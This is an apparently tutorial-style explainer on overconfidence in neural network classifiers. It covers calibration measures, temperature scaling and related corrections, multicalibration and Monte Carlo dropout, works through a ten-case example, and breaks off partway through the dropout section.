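# Uncertainty estimation, selective prediction and conformal sets as defences against overconfident neural networks

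## Why neural networks are overconfident, and what a confidence score can promise

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one label from a fixed list, and gives every label a probability. Users commonly read the highest probability as the network's confidence in its answer. The network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. For example, if it gives each of a hundred answers a probability of 95% and only eighty are right, the 95% misleads anyone who acts on it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

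An error made with low confidence does less harm than a confident one, because somebody can catch it. A hospital can pass a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low, but this helps only if confidence falls when the network is likely to be wrong. Some defences against overconfidence correct the network's probabilities after training. Others compare several versions of a network and treat disagreement as a warning, let the classifier decline doubtful cases, or return a set of labels instead of one.

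### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per label, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are positive and add up to one. For instance, logits of 2.71, 1.39 and 0 have exponentials of about 15, 4 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The simplest is the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability.

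Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding ten to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling them widens the gaps and changes the probabilities to about 0.93, 0.07 and 0.004. Confidence rises from 75% to 93%, even though the input and the predicted label are the same.

There is still a good reason to read the output as a probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the labels given the input. But training minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples, which a large network can fit completely.

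### Why training inflates the top probability

If the first label in the example above is correct, the loss is 0.29 at a probability of 0.75, and it drops to 0.07 if the logits double and to 0.02 if they triple. While the network still misclassifies many training examples, such scaling may not lower the total loss, because it also raises the loss on the errors. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), a study of networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data, proves that once a classifier has perfect training accuracy, multiplying all logits by any constant above one lowers the cross-entropy. The loss on an example equals log(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum runs over the gaps between the correct logit and each of the others. All the gaps are positive, so widening them shrinks every term. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so scaling them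 up always lowers it further.

Guo and colleagues proposed this account when they found that the deep image classifiers of their day were poorly calibrated. In one experiment, they trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into a hundred classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images worsened, which meant that the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it chose the right label more often. Guo and colleagues linked the problem to several features of network design but said they could not claim that these features caused it.

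Later experiments examined the cause more directly. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that the logit vector kept growing longer during training on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, even for images unlike any in the collection. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied small networks learning modular arithmetic. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their updates aligned strongly with a direction that scales the logits without changing any prediction. Their remedy was to remove that component from each update. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tried the remedy on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels and found that overconfidence fell while accuracy matched that of ordinary training. This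 is fairly direct evidence that scaling the logits inflates confidence, though it comes from one small image task.

Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step, limits the growth, but only at a high level. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) tracked the margin, the logarithm of the odds on the correct label, in a small network learning addition modulo 31. The margin kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay and the usual setting of the Adam optimiser, it levelled off near 18.4, where the probability on the correct label is within about one hundred-millionth of 1.

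A network is overconfident only when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, so one that attaches 99.9% to its answers and is right 99.9% of the time is well calibrated. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that growing margins do not by themselves imply poorer calibration. They widen an existing gap between confidence and accuracy when accuracy fails to rise with them. On the training examples accuracy rises to 100%, which justifies near-certainty there, but on new inputs the gap can remain. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the optimiser Muon, which produces unusually large margins. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images, where the network was overconfident in its mistakes. Larger margins increase the loss on such mistakes, as in the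 earlier example, where doubling the logits raises the loss from 1.6 to 2.7 if the second label is correct.

The training examples therefore cannot reveal the problem or be used to repair it, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training. They use these examples, called calibration data, to fit a correction, a threshold or the size of a prediction set. Calibration data must resemble the cases the network will handle in use. Guo and colleagues assume that training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution, and the reliability of the methods depends largely on some version of that assumption.

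This account also does not apply equally to every network. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) summarises newer findings that large models trained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated without any correction. This fits the mechanism, because a network trained on each example only once has little chance to fit all the labels and then keep scaling up its logits. Overconfidence is still common in networks trained on the same data many times, and fine-tuning a well-calibrated model for a particular task tends to make it overconfident.

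### Noise and ignorance

Even a well-calibrated probability of 50% can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss, where even the best model can give only the odds of heads and tails. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may also put the chances at even, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

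A single softmax output does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. The averaged probability of heads is one half if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and it is also one half if the coin is known to be fair. The two cases differ in the spread of plausible models, which is lost in averaging. This is why it helps to keep several models and compare their predictions.

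The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes may overlap when the classifier has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has a second, so what looked like irreducible noise was due to a missing feature. The boundary also depends on the choice of model. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error however many points there are. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a dispute over this kind of error. One school counts it as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within the chosen class of models, while another does not because a better class would remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the usual split of predictive uncertainty as a modelling convention and not as a property of the data.

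Collecting more examples of the same kind may do nothing to reduce uncertainty about an unfamiliar case. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two regions. All the training examples come from the first region, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second, every label equals the same hidden bit, about which the first region gives no information. A million more examples from the first region would leave the label in the second at even odds, but one example from the second would reveal it. Young uses this problem to prove that the standard mathematical measure of epistemic uncertainty and the standard definition, uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, cannot both be right in general.

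### Ten cases and three promises

A small example makes it easier to see what a user can expect from a confidence score. A classifier with three labels has made ten predictions. Each time, it gave the first label the highest probability and so chose it as the answer.

| Cases | Probabilities for the three labels | True label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | first | right |
| 5 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | second | wrong |
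| 6–8 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | first | right |
| 9 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | second | wrong |
| 10 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | third | wrong |

This example uses the same ten cases to fit each method and to check it, which keeps the arithmetic short. In real use, the calibration data and the test cases have to be separate, because a method can look better than it is on the data used to fit it. The training examples are ruled out for the same reason.

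Confidence scores are calibrated if, for every value of p, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are right. The scores in the ten cases are not calibrated. Of the five answers at 0.95, four are right (80%), and of the five at 0.75, three are right (60%).

Ranking depends only on whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, not on the values themselves. The seven right and three wrong answers here form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in eight pairs, lower confidence in three, and the same confidence in ten. The score carries some information about errors but misses a lot, as in case 5, where a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.95.

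Well-calibrated confidence scores do not necessarily rank correct predictions above errors. If a model gets seven of ten predictions right and scores each at 0.70, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores do not help find the three errors. Halving every score of a calibrated model would ruin its calibration without changing the ranking. Berta and colleagues make a related distinction in the training loss. They divide expected cross-entropy into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the outputs would remove, and refinement error, which would remain and reflects how well the outputs distinguish the classes. They found that the two errors reach their minimums at different points in training.

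Set coverage is the promise that a prediction set, which the classifier returns instead of a single label, contains the true label at a stated rate, say in at least 90% of cases. Sets holding only the top label would contain the true label in seven of the ten cases. Sets of the two most probable labels would contain it in nine, and sets of all three would contain it in all ten but would be uninformative. The rate therefore means little without the size of the sets. It is also an average over all cases. The two-label sets contain the true label in all five cases at 0.95 confidence but in four of the five at 0.75, so a patient whose record falls in the harder group would be wrong to take the overall 90% as a personal figure.

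Each family of methods aims mainly at one of these promises. Calibration methods adjust the stated probabilities towards the observed frequencies. Temperature scaling, for example, does this by dividing all the logits by one fitted number. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off, and deep ensembles train several networks separately. Both measure how much the resulting predictions disagree. Their most distinctive use is in ranking, because disagreement can reveal doubtful cases that one network's top probability misses, although averaging the predictions can also improve calibration. In selective classification, the classifier answers only when its score clears a threshold, so success depends on whether the errors rank lowest. Conformal prediction aims at set coverage, using calibration data to decide how many labels each set needs. It can use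 any of the other scores, but a poor score produces larger sets.

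## Calibration: measuring and correcting stated probabilities

The definition of calibration from the previous section can be written as a formula. Write Y for the true label of a case, Ŷ for the label the classifier chooses and P̂ for its confidence in that choice. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

The left side is the probability of a right answer among cases with confidence p. This definition covers only the top label. A stricter one covers the whole list of probabilities: among inputs that all receive 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the three labels must be correct 75%, 20% and 5% of the time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses the top-label version because it is more practical, and most of the measurements below use it too.

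### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A finite sample rarely contains the same confidence twice, so calibration cannot be measured at each exact confidence value. Guo and colleagues sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points fall on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. The ten cases from the previous section give one point at a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another at a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.60. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from a handful of cases.

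The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. For the ten cases, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.75| = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

Replacing 0.95 by 0.80 and 0.75 by 0.60 brings the ECE to zero. The classifier still gives the same ten answers, three of them wrong. The ranking is also the same, since the first five cases still score higher than the last five. Case 5, the confident mistake, now has a confidence of 0.80, the same as four right answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) point out that ECE in general can hide wrong answers that are as confident as the right ones around them, because it averages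 within each bin.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

A model can reach an ECE of zero without using its input. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that always outputs the overall frequencies of the labels. For the ten cases, these frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so every answer gets the confidence of 0.70 discussed in the previous section.

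The result also depends on the bins, and wide bins can make the error look smaller than it is. Suppose the last five cases had a confidence of 0.45 instead of 0.75, with the same 60% accuracy. Two bins would give gaps of 0.15 in opposite directions and an ECE of 0.15. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.70, so the ECE would be zero.

Narrow bins tend to overstate calibration error because each contains few cases. If a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns a confidence of 0.70 to each of five cases, its measured accuracy can be 60% or 80% but never 70%, so the measured gap is at least 0.10. Minderer and colleagues show that this upward bias is smaller for more accurate models, which can distort comparisons between models. In one family of image classifiers, they found a nearly linear relation between ECE and classification error after temperature scaling. The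 more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

Two older measures avoid bins and also reward a model for telling cases apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome. Log loss is the cross-entropy from the previous section, measured on new cases. Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. In the table below, both measures score only the confidence in each answer, counted as right or wrong, while the full versions use the probabilities of all the labels. Lower is better in every column.

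| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for cases 1–5, 0.75 for cases 6–10 | 0.15 | 0.223 | 0.684 |
| 0.70 for every case | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 for cases 1–5, 0.60 for cases 6–10 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but the one that separates the easier cases from the harder ones has a better Brier score and log loss. The original scores do worse than a constant 0.70 on both of these measures, so on these cases the harm from overconfidence outweighs the benefit of the extra information. Log loss is especially sensitive to confident mistakes such as case 5, which alone contributes 44% of the total in the first row. Both measures combine calibration error with the refinement error described in the previous section, so neither score alone shows which error is large.

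### Temperature scaling

Most corrections work on a finished network. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

The developer trains the network as usual, freezes its weights, runs it on the calibration data and stores the logits and true labels. A search then finds the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these examples when their logits are divided by T, and the system divides the logits of every new case by the same T. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers confidence, while one below 1 raises it. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so the top label and the accuracy stay the same.

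The table of ten cases lists probabilities, not logits, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the logarithms of the probabilities work equally well. The best temperature for the ten cases is about 1.64. It lowers 0.95 to 0.83 and 0.75 to 0.61, and the ECE drops from 0.15 to about 0.02. The ECE does not reach zero because a single temperature cannot match both groups exactly.

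Case 10 ends at 0.60, slightly below cases 6 to 9, because its remaining probability was split differently between the other two labels. Temperature scaling can therefore change the order of cases by confidence, though not the order of labels within a case. These changes tend to be small, so recalibration barely alters which cases a selective classifier refuses.

The fit minimises the same loss as the original training, but Mattei and Loureiro note that a single parameter is unlikely to overfit. They add that theory on very large models suggests the causes of overconfidence are more complicated.

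They also prove several elementary properties of the method. The loss is convex in 1/T, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the network makes at least one error on the calibration data, there is exactly one best temperature. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit would make the model completely certain. This is the same unbounded growth of the logits that the previous section described for training data, and it is a serious risk when the calibration set is too small to contain an error. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit slightly. However, forbidding temperatures below 1 also rules out correcting an underconfident network.

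Another result justifies describing temperature as a control on uncertainty. For any single input, a higher temperature increases the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is also the closest to the network's original output, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The result does not extend to averages over many inputs, because raising the temperature can change the overall proportions of the predicted labels in unexpected ways, even though each prediction becomes less certain.

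### More flexible corrections

Histogram binning replaces the formula with observed frequencies. It sorts the calibration data into bins by confidence and gives every later case in a bin the accuracy measured there. On the ten cases, this yields exactly 0.80 and 0.60. Because every case in a bin gets the same score, the method loses any ranking within a bin.

Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it sets the boundaries from the data and never gives a higher original score a lower corrected one. The ten cases already satisfy this condition, so the result is again 0.80 and 0.60. If the classifier had been right in three of the first five cases and four of the last five, isotonic regression would have merged the groups and given all ten cases 0.70.

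Both methods were designed for two classes. With more than two, developers can fit a separate correction for each class and then rescale the results to add up to 1, but this can change the top class and reduce accuracy.

Temperature scaling derives from Platt scaling, an older method that multiplies a two-class model's logit by one fitted number and adds another. Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to many classes in two ways. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class. Matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all the original ones, which requires 10,000 multipliers for 100 classes.

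Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only member of this linear family that never changes the top label. A more flexible correction with the same property has to be non-linear. They therefore recommend temperature scaling over the matrix version for very accurate classifiers, where changing a label is more likely to introduce an error.

### What the measurements show

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on networks of that time. The table shows some of their results as ECE in percent, calculated with 15 bins. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

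| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 13.24 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 4.52 | 5.18 | did not converge |
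| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | 4.36 | 4.77 | did not converge |

Temperature scaling removed most of the measured error by fitting a single number, and methods with more parameters seldom did better. Matrix scaling overfitted the 5,000 calibration images of CIFAR-100 so badly that it left the ResNet worse calibrated than before. The multipliers in vector scaling were nearly equal, which made it almost the same as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits, which agrees with the previous section's account that training inflates all the logits together.

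Correcting calibration improves the ECE more than it improves broader measures such as the Brier score. When Clarté and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.44 to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 10.2% to 1.7%, but the Brier score only fell from 44.3% to 42.5%. Most of the remaining score came from the network's limited ability to tell the classes apart, which no temperature can improve. Choosing the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration data gave almost identical results on real images.

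The LeNet in the table is much older and smaller than the other networks, and before correction it was far better calibrated than the ResNet on the same data. This led many to believe that larger and more accurate networks are less well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested this belief on 180 image models from 16 families. The newest families, including the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, even after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, but a model's family affected calibration more than its size did.

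The amount of training data did not explain the improvement. One ResNet, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, had an ECE of about 0.018 each time after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture is responsible, since the best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, the local filters on which ResNets are built. They did not establish this by experiment.

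Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. A model's ECE before correction is therefore a poor guide to how well it can be calibrated. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes of the underconfidence, which include architecture, large-scale pretraining and modern techniques for preventing overfitting.

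Their results also differed between kinds of images. On ImageNet, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves beat temperature scaling. On four medical datasets, temperature scaling was more reliable, although every correction helped less on three of them. One of those three has only 780 images, and flexible methods easily overfit so few. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about medical images, no method stood out. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning each cut Qwen3-VL-8B's calibration error from 0.21 to about 0.10. Hekler and colleagues also found that correction can do harm when new cases differ strongly from the calibration data.

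### Changing the training instead

Other methods are designed to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the certain target, such as (0, 1, 0), with a softer one, such as (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The loss is then lowest when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which requires that label's logit to be 2.9 higher than the others. A larger gap increases the loss, so training no longer pushes the logits apart without limit.

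Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already gets right. It multiplies the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label and γ is a setting, often 2. At that setting, an example with p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss, while one with p = 0.95 keeps a four-hundredth, so training does little to push p higher. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

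*FedLAS* (2026) describes label smoothing and focal loss as ways to raise the entropy of predictions. This helps an overconfident network but can also make it underconfident. Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* that neither loss is a proper scoring rule, so even with unlimited data the network would not learn the true probabilities. For example, if a network could be right 99% of the time, a label-smoothing target of 0.9 teaches it to understate its confidence.

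*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports an extreme case of underconfidence. A model trained with focal loss had an ECE of 0.213, which fell to 0.024 with a temperature of 0.26, equivalent to multiplying the logits by almost four. The temperature was fitted on the test data, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new patients, but the model was clearly underconfident.

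Temperature scaling takes so little compute that a change to training is worthwhile only if the network is still better after both versions have been scaled. Horowitz and Gal compared ordinary cross-entropy, six existing training methods and one of their own in this way, tuning each method identically. On the CIFAR datasets, the methods' ECE ranged from 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling and from 0.5 to 1.1 after it. Fitting one number to an ordinary network could therefore provide most of the apparent advantage in calibration.

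Differences in log loss remained after temperature scaling. In all four CIFAR experiments, label smoothing was worse than plain cross-entropy and focal loss was better. But label smoothing did clearly better than cross-entropy on a collection of newsgroup posts, and focal loss did clearly worse on a table of forest measurements. Horowitz and Gal did not test mixup, though they cite earlier evidence that it improves calibration.

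Their own method penalises the network for making different predictions on examples it represents as similar. After temperature scaling, the method had the lowest log loss in seven of eight experiments on images and tables. This suggests that training can improve more than the overall scale of the network's confidence, although the gains on tables and text were small.

*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) tested evidential learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each label. On one dataset, evidential learning had an ECE of 0.051 to 0.060 before temperature scaling, compared with 0.077 to 0.085 for cross-entropy. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE, at 0.025 to 0.031 compared with 0.039 to 0.044 for evidential learning. On a second dataset, evidential learning had no advantage even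 before scaling.

Some methods add extra terms, called auxiliary losses, to the cross-entropy. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, removed four such terms from their classifier one at a time and found no significant change in accuracy or calibration. This is weak evidence against auxiliary losses in general, because the experiment used only CIFAR-10 and three training runs per version, and did not include label smoothing or focal loss. The full method's reported ECE also varies, from 0.010 in the main comparison to 0.024 in this experiment.

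### Calibration within groups

A classifier can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every group of people. Suppose the ten cases, with their corrected scores of 0.80 and 0.60, are patients from two hospitals. Cases 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 come from the first hospital, and the others from the second. At the first hospital, the average confidence is 0.72 and all five answers are right. At the second, it is 0.68 and only two of five are right. The classifier is underconfident by 0.28 at the first hospital and overconfident by 0.28 at the second, yet the overall ECE is zero. With only five patients per hospital, this pattern could arise by chance, but the same cancellation can occur in a sample of any size.

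Temperature scaling with one shared temperature cannot fix this, because the first hospital needs a temperature below 1 and the second needs one above 1. Any value that improves calibration at one hospital worsens it at the other. Fitting a separate temperature for each hospital would work here, but patients also differ in age, sex and illness, and these groups overlap.

Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires scores to be calibrated within each group the developer lists in advance, including groups that overlap. A common procedure searches for a group and a confidence level at which confidence and accuracy differ by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts the scores of those cases to close the gap, then searches again because the shift may have created a new gap in an overlapping group. Each shift lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, and that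 score cannot fall below zero, so the search eventually stops.

Meeting this requirement takes a lot of data. With 20 non-overlapping groups and ten confidence levels, 5,000 calibration examples leave an average of 25 for each combination. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 25 cases has a standard error of eight percentage points. A gap of that size between stated confidence and measured accuracy may be noise, and correcting it could make the scores worse.

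Calibrating over ever smaller groups would eventually mean calibrating each input individually. Horowitz and Gal define the error at a single input as the difference between the stated confidence and the true probability that the answer is right. That probability cannot be observed, because a labelled example shows only whether one answer was right, so their method uses information from similar examples. They prove that averaging the confidence of two neighbours with the same predicted label helps only if the expected squared difference between their calibration errors is larger than that between their true chances of being right. If both are overconfident by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that overconfidence.

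## Monte Carlo dropout: repeated predictions from one randomly thinned network

Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction several times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and treats disagreement between the results as a sign of uncertainty. Temperature scaling and the other corrections in the previous section adjust the output of a single pass through the network.

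### Leaving dropout on

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). At each training step, a random mask sets the outputs of some units to zero. The dropout rate is the probability of switching off each unit, often 0.5 in the hidden layers. A layer of ten units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, so dropout trains many different thinned networks that share one set of weights.

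In ordinary use, dropout is off and the full network makes one prediction. Every unit's output is scaled down to make up for the larger number of active units. At a dropout rate of 0.2, for example, each output is multiplied by 0.8. Labach and colleagues describe this single pass as an approximate average over the thinned networks.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. The user runs the same input through the network T times, with a new mask each time, and averages the T lists of probabilities. The average gives the predicted label and its probability, and the spread of the T results measures the uncertainty.

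Gal and Ghahramani trained a small network on handwritten digits and gave it twelve images of a 1 at increasing angles of rotation. They ran each image through the network 100 times. As the angle increased, the predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images classified as 5, the outputs varied so widely between runs that Gal and Ghahramani thought it unreasonable to accept the label and suggested asking a person instead.

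Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them beyond the range of the data. With dropout off, one network gave a clearly wrong value with high confidence. With dropout on, the average prediction was still wrong, but the spread was wider, so a user would have had a warning. They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

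### The Bayesian argument

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, although many other sets may fit the data about as well. A Bayesian treatment keeps them all. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data. The prediction for an input x then averages over all possible weights w:

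p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

This integral is intractable for practical networks. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. This amounts to minimising

−E_q[log p(data | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence described in the previous section, which grows as q moves away from the prior.

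Gal and Ghahramani choose q so that each draw from it is the learned weights with those of random units set to zero, as in dropout. Estimating the first term with one draw per training example gives the usual loss under a random mask. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately weight decay. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits q. Averaging T passes estimates the integral by random sampling, which is why the method is called Monte Carlo dropout.

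Under certain assumptions, dropout training approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one stacks several of them. The derivation assumes a Gaussian prior, independent masks, wide layers and dropout before every layer of weights. Weight decay must also match the prior, the assumed noise and the number of training examples.

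None of this shows that q is close to the true posterior, because the fit finds only the best distribution of the dropout form, which may still be a poor match. Practice also departs from the assumptions. In the digit experiment, Gal and Ghahramani applied dropout only before the last layer, so the passes could not reflect any uncertainty about the earlier weights.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy offers a way to separate disagreement between passes from doubt within each pass. For a list of probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

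H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

in bits. It is zero when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the passes + mutual information

The mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the mask would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It is zero if all passes give the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Two cases with two possible labels show the difference:

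| Probability of the first label | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every pass | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 in half the passes, 0.01 in the other half | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

As with the two coins in the first section, the average doesn't show the difference between the two cases. Every thinned network gives the label a probability of about one half in the first case, while in the second each gives a probability close to 0 or 1, with some networks near 0 and others near 1.

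Researchers commonly read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The distinction helps when labels are expensive, because labelling a case on which plausible models disagree can rule some of them out, whereas labelling a random outcome such as a coin toss adds little information. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used such a split with another type of Bayesian network to choose the most informative new examples.

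This reading is valid only if the differences between passes reflect what the data leave undetermined. The formula applies to any collection of predictions. With dropout, the mutual information also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

### The ten cases with dropout on

Suppose the classifier from the first section makes each of its ten predictions repeatedly with dropout on. In nine cases, every pass gives the probabilities in the original table. In case 5, the confident mistake, half the passes still give 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, but the other half give 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The averages are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03.

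The network still wrongly gives the first label for case 5, but its confidence has dropped from 0.95 to 0.60, the lowest of all the cases. Among the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer now has higher confidence in 15, up from eight, and the other six are ties. The Brier score for the chosen answers improves from 0.223 to 0.168.

Calibration hardly changes. With one bin for each confidence value, the ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.155. Cases 6 to 10 still have a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 60%, because the passes agree on them. Averaging can lower confidence where passes disagree, but it does not compare confidence with the observed error rate, so the result may still need temperature scaling.

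The mutual information is 0.43 bits for case 5 and zero for the rest, so it flags case 5 but misses the errors in cases 9 and 10. The top probability at least ranks those two below cases 1 to 4. Disagreement between passes therefore adds to the ordinary confidence score here but cannot replace it. The example also favours the method, because passes are not guaranteed to disagree on a confident mistake.

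### What sets the spread

A Bayesian posterior narrows as data accumulate. An estimate of a coin's bias, for example, is far more precise after 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips than after five heads in ten. Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper that the spread of dropout's predictions need not narrow this way.

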